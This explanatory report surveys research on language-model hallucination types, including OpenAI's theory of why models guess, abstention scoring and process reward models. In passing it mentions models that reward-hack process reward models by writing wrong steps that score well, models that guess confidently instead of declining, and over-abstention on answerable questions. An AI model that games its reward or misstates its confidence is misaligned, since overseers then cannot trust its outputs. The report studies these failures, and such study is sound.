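# Does training away one kind of language model error reduce other kinds?

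## Kinds of model error and what transfer between them means

A large language model learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes answers by making that prediction repeatedly. These answers can contain different kinds of errors, such as a misstated birthday, a wrong subtraction, a conclusion that the model's own facts don't support, or a citation to a book that doesn't exist. Developers have methods for reducing each kind, but it is much less clear whether a method aimed at one kind affects the others. Training a model to reason carefully should also make it misstate fewer birthdays if the two kinds of error share a cause, but otherwise it may improve the model's proofs without improving its accuracy on birthdays.

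Take the question "Was Charles Darwin already fifty when *On the Origin of Species* came out? Give a source." Darwin's date of birth was 12 February 1809 and the book appeared on 24 November 1859, so the answer is yes, by about nine months. A model can go wrong here in at least four ways:

- It puts Darwin's birth in 1819, subtracts correctly and answers no. This is an *entity-fact error*, a false statement about a particular person, place, work or event.
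- It has both dates right but works out 1859 − 1809 as 40. This is an *arithmetic slip*, a wrong calculation inside an otherwise sound method.
- It gets as far as 50, then concludes that Darwin had not yet turned fifty because the birthday fell in February and the book came out in November. This is an *invalid inference*, a step that does not follow from the steps or facts before it.
- It answers yes and cites a biography that does not exist, which is a *fabricated reference*.

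Some questions have no answer, and a model can make an error by giving one. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024), a study of errors in step-by-step solutions, gives the example of a user who asks for the population of Atlantis and is told it is 1.2 million.

Researchers often call several of these kinds of error "hallucination". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, and gives the example of a chatbot that produced three wrong titles for a researcher's doctoral dissertation and three wrong birthdays. From here on, this report uses a wider definition that also includes plausible but unsupported statements. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, and most reported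 a single error rate that did not separate kinds of error. Such a rate is of little use for this question because it can fall while one kind of error becomes more common.

### Premises and inferences

A model that takes Darwin's birth year to be 1819 and subtracts correctly has an unsupported premise and valid steps. One that starts from the correct year, 1809, but gets 40 has a sound premise and a bad step. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, separates these errors because they need different repairs. Someone has to recheck the source of the value in the first case and correct the step in the second. Practice at subtraction does not correct the birth year, nor does looking up the year help a model that cannot subtract. On this division, arithmetic slips and invalid inferences are both failures of inference,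 while entity-fact errors and fabricated references are normally failures of premise. The survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar division between knowledge-based and logic-based hallucination.

A grader who sees only a model's final answer can tell that it is wrong, but not what to fix. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) sorted a small model's wrong solutions into six types and then planted each type in correct solutions. One problem is to find the size of a class in which two thirds of the pupils have brown eyes, half of those also have black hair, and six pupils have both. The correct solution doubles 6 to get 12 and multiplies by 3/2 to get 18. A calculation error turns 6 × 2 into about 10.4 and the answer into 15.6. An invented number, 8 in place of 6, leads to 24 through steps that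 are all valid. A wrong operator in the last step, multiplying by 2 instead of dividing by it, gives 72.

On harder puzzles, a false premise can look like bad logic. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave several models graph-colouring problems. The harder set had eight points, a list of links between them and four colours, and no two linked points could share a colour. Most of the wrong answers were that a solvable puzzle was impossible, but the models had often added links that were not in the prompt. Of 39 such wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematical version of the puzzles, 33 would have been correct if the invented links had existed. That is good evidence, though not proof, that the invented links caused the errors. For Grok 3 Mini at its low effort setting, the same was true of only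 17 of 143. More training in logic would probably not fix the main fault in DeepSeek-R1, but it might fix the main fault in Grok 3 Mini.

Premise errors may need more than one remedy. Kim and colleagues asked a model the same question in about thirty phrasings and under several instructions and sampling settings. If the model gave the right answer in any of these trials, it contained the fact but had not answered correctly when first asked. If it never did, the fact was probably missing or inaccessible. They also re-evaluated 14 existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, and the methods for reducing it worked far better on errors that rephrasing could fix. A model that answers 1819 may therefore need new information or just a better prompt.

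Detecting different kinds of error also seems to draw on different abilities. Li and colleagues trained a separate small detector for each of six error types. These detectors beat two commercial chatbots of the time at finding steps that contradicted the question or an earlier step. The chatbots were better at detecting false and invented facts, which Li and colleagues attributed mainly to the chatbots' size and greater knowledge.

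The boundary between these two kinds of error is usable but blurry. Two annotators in the group behind the 312-paper survey independently labelled 334 steps from 48 solutions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.65 for unsupported premises and 0.73 for invalid inferences. In one example from *FG-PRM*, a model states that a week has seven days, then correctly multiplies 6 by 24 to get 144 hours. Li and colleagues class the error as a logical inconsistency, but the 6 could equally be called an invented premise. Small differences between two error rates may therefore partly reflect who did the labelling.

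### How developers try to reduce errors

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

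Four interventions matter most here. *Process supervision* rewards or penalises each step of the reasoning, often using a *process reward model*, a second model that scores steps. The usual alternative, *outcome supervision*, rewards only the final answer. *Truthfulness fine-tuning* is further training that rewards true statements over false ones. *Abstention training* rewards a model for declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", when it would otherwise be likely to answer wrongly.

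In *retrieval*, a search system finds documents and the model answers from them, which does not have to involve training. Retrieval has its own standard, *source faithfulness*, which means saying only what the supplied documents support, even if they are wrong or leave out something true.

### Positive, zero and negative transfer

*Transfer* is a change in the rate of one kind of error caused by an intervention aimed at another. If the intervention changes the rate from *e* to *e′*, transfer is *e* − *e′*. Suppose a model gives false dates in answer to 30% of history questions, and process supervision then reduces its invalid inferences. If the rate of false dates falls to 25%, transfer is positive, at 5 percentage points. If it stays at 30%, transfer is zero, and if it rises to 33%, transfer is negative, at −3 points. Zero transfer is the hardest to establish, because a small test will often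 show no clear change whether or not there is transfer. With 100 questions, the standard error on a rate of 30% is about 4.6 points, so neither the fall nor the rise would be strong evidence of transfer.

Ideally the evidence would fill a table like this one, with a measured number in every cell:

| Intervention | Arithmetic slips | Invalid inferences | Entity-fact errors | Fabricated references | Answers to unanswerable questions |
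| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process supervision | target | target | transfer | transfer | transfer |
| Truthfulness fine-tuning | transfer | transfer | target | transfer | transfer |
| Abstention training | transfer | transfer | target | transfer | target |
| Retrieval | transfer | transfer | target | target | transfer |

The targets are the usual ones, and a particular experiment may have a different target. That leaves thirteen cells for transfer, and none can safely be filled by copying another. *A helps B while B hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) showed this for training tasks drawn from a single collection of neuroscience papers. On one model, training on definitions instead of an average task raised accuracy by 5.3 points on questions that combine several facts. Adding those questions to the training mix lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Of the 28 pairs of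 tasks, three had clearly opposite effects in the two directions on that model, and four did on a model from another family.

*Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) provides something close to a complete table of transfer between tasks. The study fine-tuned each of nine models on one benchmark in one language at a time, then retested it on all the other combinations. When the language stayed the same and the benchmark changed, accuracy rose by 0.81 points on average. The median gain was only 0.17, so a minority of large gains accounted for much of the average, and in 11.4% of cases accuracy fell by a point or more. Training on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, helped the other benchmarks most, while TruthfulQA's own scores were the most vulnerable to training on something else. These results are mildly encouraging for positive transfer, but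 a benchmark score mixes different kinds of error. A wrong answer on a science exam, for example, can come from a missing fact or a bad deduction.

### Fewer errors without more knowledge

A falling error count can mislead because a model can make fewer errors without getting more answers right. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. After further training, it gets 38 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer the other 42.

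| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 40 | 38 |
| Wrong | 60 | 20 |
| Declined | 0 | 42 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 40% | 38% |
| Answer rate (attempted ÷ all questions) | 100% | 58% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | 60 ÷ 60 = 100% | 20 ÷ 62 = 32% |

The model now declines many of the questions it would have got wrong, so errors have fallen by two thirds without any increase in its knowledge. This still helps the user, because 66% of the model's answers are now right (38 of 58), up from 40%.

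The bottom row of the table is what *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) calls the hallucination rate, except that the paper also counts partly correct answers among the non-correct ones. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, so a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. The rate can vary quite separately from accuracy. In the paper's tests, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both answered 39% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, yet its hallucination rate was 26%.

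OpenAI has published figures very close to the invented ones above. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini model answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Wrong answers therefore made up 99% of o4-mini's non-correct responses and 33% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's. Because these are two different models, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one training step, but it does show that the pattern occurs in real systems.

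The drop from 40 right answers to 38 may reflect *over-abstention*, where a model declines questions that it could have answered correctly. But two is only the net loss, so the model might have lost ten right answers and gained eight. Only a question-by-question comparison would show this.

Suppose the same training also makes the model decline difficult sums. It will make fewer arithmetic slips, and the table of interventions will show positive transfer, even though the model subtracts no better than before. This counts as transfer under the definition because the error rate fell, but a developer who wanted better arithmetic could tell only from the answer rate that the model had not improved. Long answers raise a similar problem, because a model that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to make a false one.

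### What a clean test needs

A clean test starts from one model and changes one factor. To test process supervision, researchers can reward one copy of the model for its steps and another for its final answers, using the same problems and the same amount of training. Without the second copy, any change might come from the extra training on mathematics rather than the kind of reward.

The test then measures both the targeted and untargeted kinds of error on a fixed set of questions with the same graders. If the intervention targeted invalid inferences but did not reduce them, an unchanged rate of false dates is not evidence about transfer. Researchers also need to report the answer rate alongside both error rates.

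Yu and colleagues set similar conditions for the narrower question of whether an intervention can improve reasoning while making a model less reliable on facts. They found no comparison in 58 sources that established such an effect. They also ask researchers to decide in advance how large the gain in reasoning and the loss in factual reliability must be to count. A comparison that fails their test leaves open whether the intervention does harm.

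Even a study that trains on one error type at a time can have a weakness. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) examines models that complete computer code and sometimes invent names in it. The researchers fine-tuned copies of one model on about 32,000 examples each, with a single error type per copy: invented methods, invented parameters, undefined variables or invented imports (lines that load outside code). On a benchmark that covers all four types, the copies trained on methods, parameters and variables each matched the developer's real code about 57% of the time, compared with 43% for the original model. The researchers conclude that training on any one of those three types transfers to the other two.

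One problem with these runs is that the models trained only on the correct code and never saw the invented names. Another is that the examples for methods, parameters and variables came from the same pool of code, so the three training sets may have been too alike for any difference to show. The import examples did differ, because the model had to fill in an import line. The copy trained on them scored 25.5%, apparently because it had learned to write short import-like lines everywhere. This low score is poor evidence of negative transfer, since the benchmark counts only exact matches and a stray import line fails whether or not the names in it are real.

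## What theory predicts about shared and separate causes

The most developed theory of what causes these different kinds of error is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI by Adam Kalai and three colleagues. According to the paper, a model makes errors after pretraining even if all its training text was true, and the causes vary with the kind of error. The paper also argues that so many errors survive later training because most tests reward guessing, which could affect errors of every kind.

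### Why pretraining produces errors

Every plausible text that a model might write is either valid, and belongs to the set V, or an error, and belongs to the set E. A pretrained model gives each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to E. OpenAI relates this rate to a task that seems easier, judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the texts in this task are valid ones from the same source as the training data. The other half are errors picked from E, each with equal probability.

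Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If the source of the training data contains no errors, then for any model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the source. When the texts are answers to prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, and the threshold becomes 1 divided by that smallest number.

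The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The model produces each error above the threshold with probability greater than 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, so such errors add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. If these make up 30% of real text, a model with δ = 0 also puts 30% of its output below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the 30% must be errors.

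The term δ is a weak measure of calibration, which normally means how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if it were large, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a model has seen none of a group's birthdays and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. It gives each true date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every true date and is wrong on half of the task. Each person has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, and δ is zero because no answer passes the threshold. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

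### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. OpenAI calls such facts arbitrary, and models them by assuming that the right answer to each question is random, independent of all the others and written in only one way. A question is a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. If *sr* is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*, then with a probability of at least 99%:

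error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The usual summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter for small collections, though. With 100 million examples the bound is about 18% (less δ), but with one million it is only about 8%. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version that did not allow for prompts or for "I don't know".

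The errors in this result are on facts that the model never saw, not on facts it saw once. Singletons matter because, as Alan Turing worked out, the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. The paper constructs a calibrated model that remembers every fact in its training data, including singletons, and still has an error rate close to *sr*.

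### Which kinds of error the theory covers

The general bound applies to any set of errors, so it covers all the kinds in this report, but this does not mean they share a cause. The bound is high wherever valid and invalid texts are hard to tell apart, and OpenAI lists several quite different reasons why they can be. The right-hand column below matches these reasons to the kinds of error defined earlier.

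| Cause | Example | Closest kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pattern to learn | A birthday that appears in one obituary, or nowhere | Entity-fact error |
| A model poorly suited to the task | Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK | Arithmetic slip |
| A computation that is too hard | Decrypting a coded message | Wrong result of a calculation |
| A question unlike the training text | Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead? | Invalid inference |
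| False statements in the training text | A common misconception | False belief about the world |

In the letter-counting example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word contains one. Models read text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count even when the model isn't missing any fact. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and answered correctly.

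Fabricated references are harder to fit into the theory. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the theory, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that most publications turn up several times online, in CVs, journal references and announcements. Few should therefore appear only once in the training data, and errors should be rare, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. This is plausible, but they don't test it directly. If they are right, fabricated references have less in common with wrong birthdays than they appear to.

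There is no separate theorem for invalid inferences. The general bound applies to them, but calculating it requires measuring how well a model can distinguish valid steps from invalid ones.

### The incentive to guess

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. OpenAI notes that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a system escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated, as measured by δ. Later training could push a language model in the same direction, but the way tests are usually scored discourages it.

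Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and none by declining, so answering scores better whenever *p* is above zero, even if the answer is a random guess at someone's birthday. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, only one gave any credit for declining, and even on that one, an answer with factual errors might score higher than declining.

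Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and that simplifies to *p* > *t*. A model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points and should decline.

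Instructions alone can greatly affect a model's errors. Kalai and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with and without telling the model that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure.

| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

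The model's knowledge was the same in both runs, but its error rate more than tripled. The incentives also affect which methods developers adopt. When GPT-5 answered each question twice and declined if the answers disagreed, its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 on a metric that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

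Stating a penalty was not enough to make models follow the threshold, because they were too confident in their answers. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four leading models in the study scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Better reasoning with the same facts

A model can do much better on a task even if reducing one kind of error doesn't reduce any other kind. Suppose a task needs three facts, each of which the model gets right with probability 0.8, and ten inference steps, each right with probability 0.95. If all thirteen are independent, the model succeeds with probability 0.8³ × 0.95¹⁰, or about 31%. If process supervision then raises the accuracy of each step to 0.99 and leaves the accuracy of each fact at 0.8, the model succeeds about 46% of the time.

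| | All three facts right | All ten steps right | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 51% | 60% | 31% |
| Steps improved to 0.99 | 51% | 90% | 46% |
| Steps perfect | 51% | 100% | 51% |

The success rate has risen by half, but the model still gets one fact in five wrong. Transfer to entity-fact errors is zero, and better reasoning alone cannot raise success above 51%. Someone who saw only the task score might well conclude that the model had become more factual. If fact accuracy had also risen, say from 0.80 to 0.85, success would be about 56%.

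This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 blog post about the OpenAI paper, points out that errors within a single text tend to occur together. If the model gets either all three facts right, with probability 0.8, or none of them, the ceiling is 80%, and the same improvement in steps raises success from 48% to 72%. Better reasoning might also help a model detect a conflict between two of its facts and correct one. The calculation rules out this kind of transfer by holding fact accuracy fixed.

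### Three predictions

The OpenAI paper makes no predictions about transfer. The three below are inferences from the theory.

Changed incentives could affect every kind of error. The argument about guessing does not depend on the subject of a question, so a model that learns to decline when it is unsure of a date might also decline when it is unsure of a sum or a reference. If this happens, the model should answer fewer questions, and the errors it makes confidently should not decrease. The experiments on abstention test whether training on one kind of question affects others in this way.

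Added knowledge should reduce errors only on the facts it covers, unless those facts follow a pattern. Learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model with another's, because the two are independent. But a model that learns which county a village is in can also infer the country.

Better calculation should help only on tasks that use it. *Paper close reading* tests two of OpenAI's examples on the DeepSeek chatbot. Turning on extended reasoning corrected the chatbot's count of the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but it still made up birthdays for Adam Kalai, in more elaborate ways than before. When the prompt offered the option of saying it did not know the birthday, the chatbot did so, with or without extended reasoning. These are only a handful of trials on one chatbot, but they fit both the prediction about calculation and the one about incentives.

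### Objections to the theory

*Paper close reading* also questions whether uncertainty plays much of a role in reasoning errors. In its example, a chatbot solving *x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0 correctly reaches *x* + 1 = ±√2 and then writes *x* = 1 ± √2, with the wrong sign on the 1. The chatbot has the facts it needs and may not be unsure of anything. The general bound still applies to this error, but a penalty for wrong answers would prevent it only if the model had some indication that the step was doubtful. The prediction about incentives is therefore weaker for slips like this one than for factual errors.

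The same author asks why, if benchmarks reward guessing, the leading models hallucinate less than they used to while their benchmark scores keep rising. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both recognised that they did not know Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially and that many methods reduce them. They claim that scoring by accuracy works against these methods. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the incentive to guess one of several influences on hallucination, and the theory does not estimate how strong that influence is.

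Another objection is that a model can get a fact wrong even though it was in the training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat a model as a limited memory that must distinguish true statements from a far larger number of plausible false ones. To accept every true fact while wrongly accepting only a share ε of the false statements, the memory needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits for a 1% rate of false acceptance and 10 bits for 0.1%, and the number of bits grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. For a model trained to estimate how likely each statement is, they prove that the best use of limited memory is to be confident about all the facts and also about some falsehoods. This is true even when the training data is perfect and the model has seen every fact.

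Their result supplements the singleton bound, which concerns facts that the model never saw. It also points to possible negative transfer, because a model with a fixed amount of memory can accept fewer falsehoods only by forgetting or refusing more truths. Guo and Li argue that language and reasoning compete with arbitrary facts for memory and usually take priority. If so, training in reasoning could in principle make a model worse on facts, though they did not test this.

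*The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates the two sources of error directly. If there are *K* possible answers, perfect recall needs log₂ *K* bits of memory per fact, which is about 8.5 bits for a birthday. In the paper's experiments, training a small, fixed number of weights on additional unrelated facts raised the error rate on the facts already in the training set. Adding facts might therefore harm recall of others, which is worse than the zero transfer the simple theory predicts.

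A more serious problem for the predictions is that models often contain facts that they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without a reasoning phase, could not recall 25–33% of them. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Developers probably prioritise Wikipedia in training, so the share of missing facts is likely to be higher for obscure birthdays.

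Models can also know the relevant facts and still choose the wrong answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Models had to choose between the two scientists using only the description and the names. Separate questions tested whether the models knew the deciding fact about each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, chose wrongly on 23.9% of 2,925 items, and in 61% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. In each of the eight model settings, models answered both separate questions wrongly in at most 5.5% of their errors. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, models made no errors in six of the eight settings.

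Hu and colleagues explain this as a contest between the evidence in a prompt and the model's priors, meaning associations common in its training text. For example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, presumably because short distances are associated with walking, even though the car has to come too. There is good evidence that models fail to use facts they have, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers could not see the training data, and the obvious test gave the opposite result from the one their explanation predicts. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. The researchers suggest that more specific associations cause the errors, such as a link between a scientist and a particular award.

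A defender of OpenAI's theory could fairly classify these failures under "a model poorly suited to the task", but that category would then cover almost any error a model makes with the facts available, and it would predict very little. The scientist test also forced the models to choose between two names, so it did not test whether they would have declined to answer if they could.

Both studies make knowledge and reasoning harder to separate, which matters for the third prediction. On the scientist questions, more reasoning cut errors from 23.9% to 6.2% for Claude and from 11.8% to 10.3% for GPT-5.2, while errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 2.5% to 3.2%. These comparisons changed how much a model reasoned before answering, not its training. If training in reasoning has a similar effect, it could reduce entity-fact errors without adding facts, but only where the model already contains the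 fact it needs.

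## Experiments that reward correct reasoning

Researchers could test whether training a model to reason better also reduces its factual errors by rewarding correct reasoning steps and then counting the model's false statements. Most experiments with step-by-step rewards use mathematics problems and count only right answers. They are good tests of whether the rewards improve mathematical reasoning, but weak evidence about whether they reduce factual errors.

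### How a process reward model works

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. In one problem, the task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model wrote *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, with *x* as the numerator, and multiplied out to get 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, which leads to the right answer, 14. If the model had written 5*x* = 6*x* − 7, the labellers would have marked that step negative and stopped there.

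The process reward model is a language model trained further to predict these labels. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which gives an estimated probability that every step is correct. Four steps with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.10 give 0.09. If the last score were 0.96, the result would be 0.87. Other researchers use the lowest step score instead. An outcome reward model gives the solution a single score and learns only from whether final answers were right.

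Human labels are expensive, so some researchers generate labels automatically. For Math-Shepherd, an open process reward model, they had a language model finish each partial solution several times and used the results to estimate how good the latest step was. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The simplest use of these scores is to choose among solutions. A solver (the model that answers the questions) writes many solutions to one problem, and the one with the highest score is chosen. Weighted voting instead adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer, and the answer with the highest total is chosen. Suppose two solutions reach 14, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and three reach 7, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A simple majority vote gives 7, but weighted voting gives 14, by 1.5 to 0.6.

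Choosing this way leaves the solver unchanged. It can replace a false date only if the solver sometimes produces the right one and the scorer rates it higher. Using the scores as a reward changes the solver, but it risks reward hacking, where the solver learns to write incorrect steps that score well. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) lists reward hacking among the common weaknesses of process reward models.

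### Wrong steps behind right answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school math. They counted wrong final answers separately from right answers whose solutions had at least one faulty step. An example of the second kind comes from a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly got 6 masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get the right answer, 12.

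Most of their process supervision was imitation of worked solutions written by people, a looser form of supervision than rewarding individual steps. In every row below, the solver wrote 96 solutions to each problem.

| Training of the solver | How a solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
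| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reward for steps | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same rate of wrong answers, but the solver rewarded only for answers had many more faulty steps. The size of this gap is uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The rates were 7.9% for the solver rewarded only for answers and 4.8% for the other when counting only faults that both annotators saw, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting faults that either annotator saw.

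The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at avoiding faulty steps, although it had never seen step labels. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the answer-based labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where a wrong step can more easily lead to a good result than in mathematics. *PRIME* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward by rewarding a solver only when its answer is right and its working is consistent with that answer.

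The solver could use a calculator, so most of the faulty steps were probably invalid inferences or misread quantities, not arithmetic slips. But annotators marked any step that contained incorrect information, and Uesato and colleagues did not sort the faults by kind. They also did not test the solvers on factual questions. On pre-algebra problems from another collection, all the solvers got 60–70% wrong, and the type of supervision made no noticeable difference.

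A reward model can also reduce errors without improving the solver. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems whose chosen solutions had the lowest scores, the share of attempted problems it got wrong fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### Tests on unfamiliar exams

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, models based on GPT-4 and about 800,000 step labels. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The main comparison with outcome supervision was confounded because the outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as much data, drawn from different solutions. They therefore trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using the large process reward model to supply the labels. Process supervision produced the better reward model at every amount of data.

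They then tried the large reward models on recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, which were too new to be in GPT-4's pretraining data. The solver wrote 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
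| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

In chemistry, the process reward model beat the outcome reward model by about seven questions. No single exam is therefore strong evidence, but the process reward model did better on all four. Step checking seems to carry over from mathematics to the physical sciences. It is unclear which errors it prevented, because only final answers were graded. Lightman and colleagues give invented facts as one reason for their work but did not count them.

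### From mathematics to law and medicine

The benefit shrinks quickly in subjects with less calculation. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics-trained reward models on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to 150 questions in each. A small solver wrote 16 solutions per question. The table shows how many percentage points weighted voting gained over a simple majority for two of these models.

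| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

One question is worth about 0.7 points, so most of the gains in the last four rows amount to a single question or less. This fits the prediction that better calculation helps only on tasks that use it. But a scorer could fail in law either because it doesn't know the law or because it has learned only what mistakes in mathematics look like.

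The second reason seems to be at least part of the explanation. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), a scorer trained on mathematics correctly judged 45.5% of faulty mathematics solutions, compared with 24.4% in physics, 14.0% in medicine, 13.2% in biology and 10.9% in logic. Logic problems presumably need the least outside knowledge, so missing facts are unlikely to explain why the score was lowest there.

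Training on logic does not help much with mathematics either. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a scorer on 20,000 artificial examples of symbolic reasoning and tested it on mathematics. Its F1 score, which balances catching errors against accepting correct solutions, rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. The training improved the scorer's performance on mathematics, but it was still poor.

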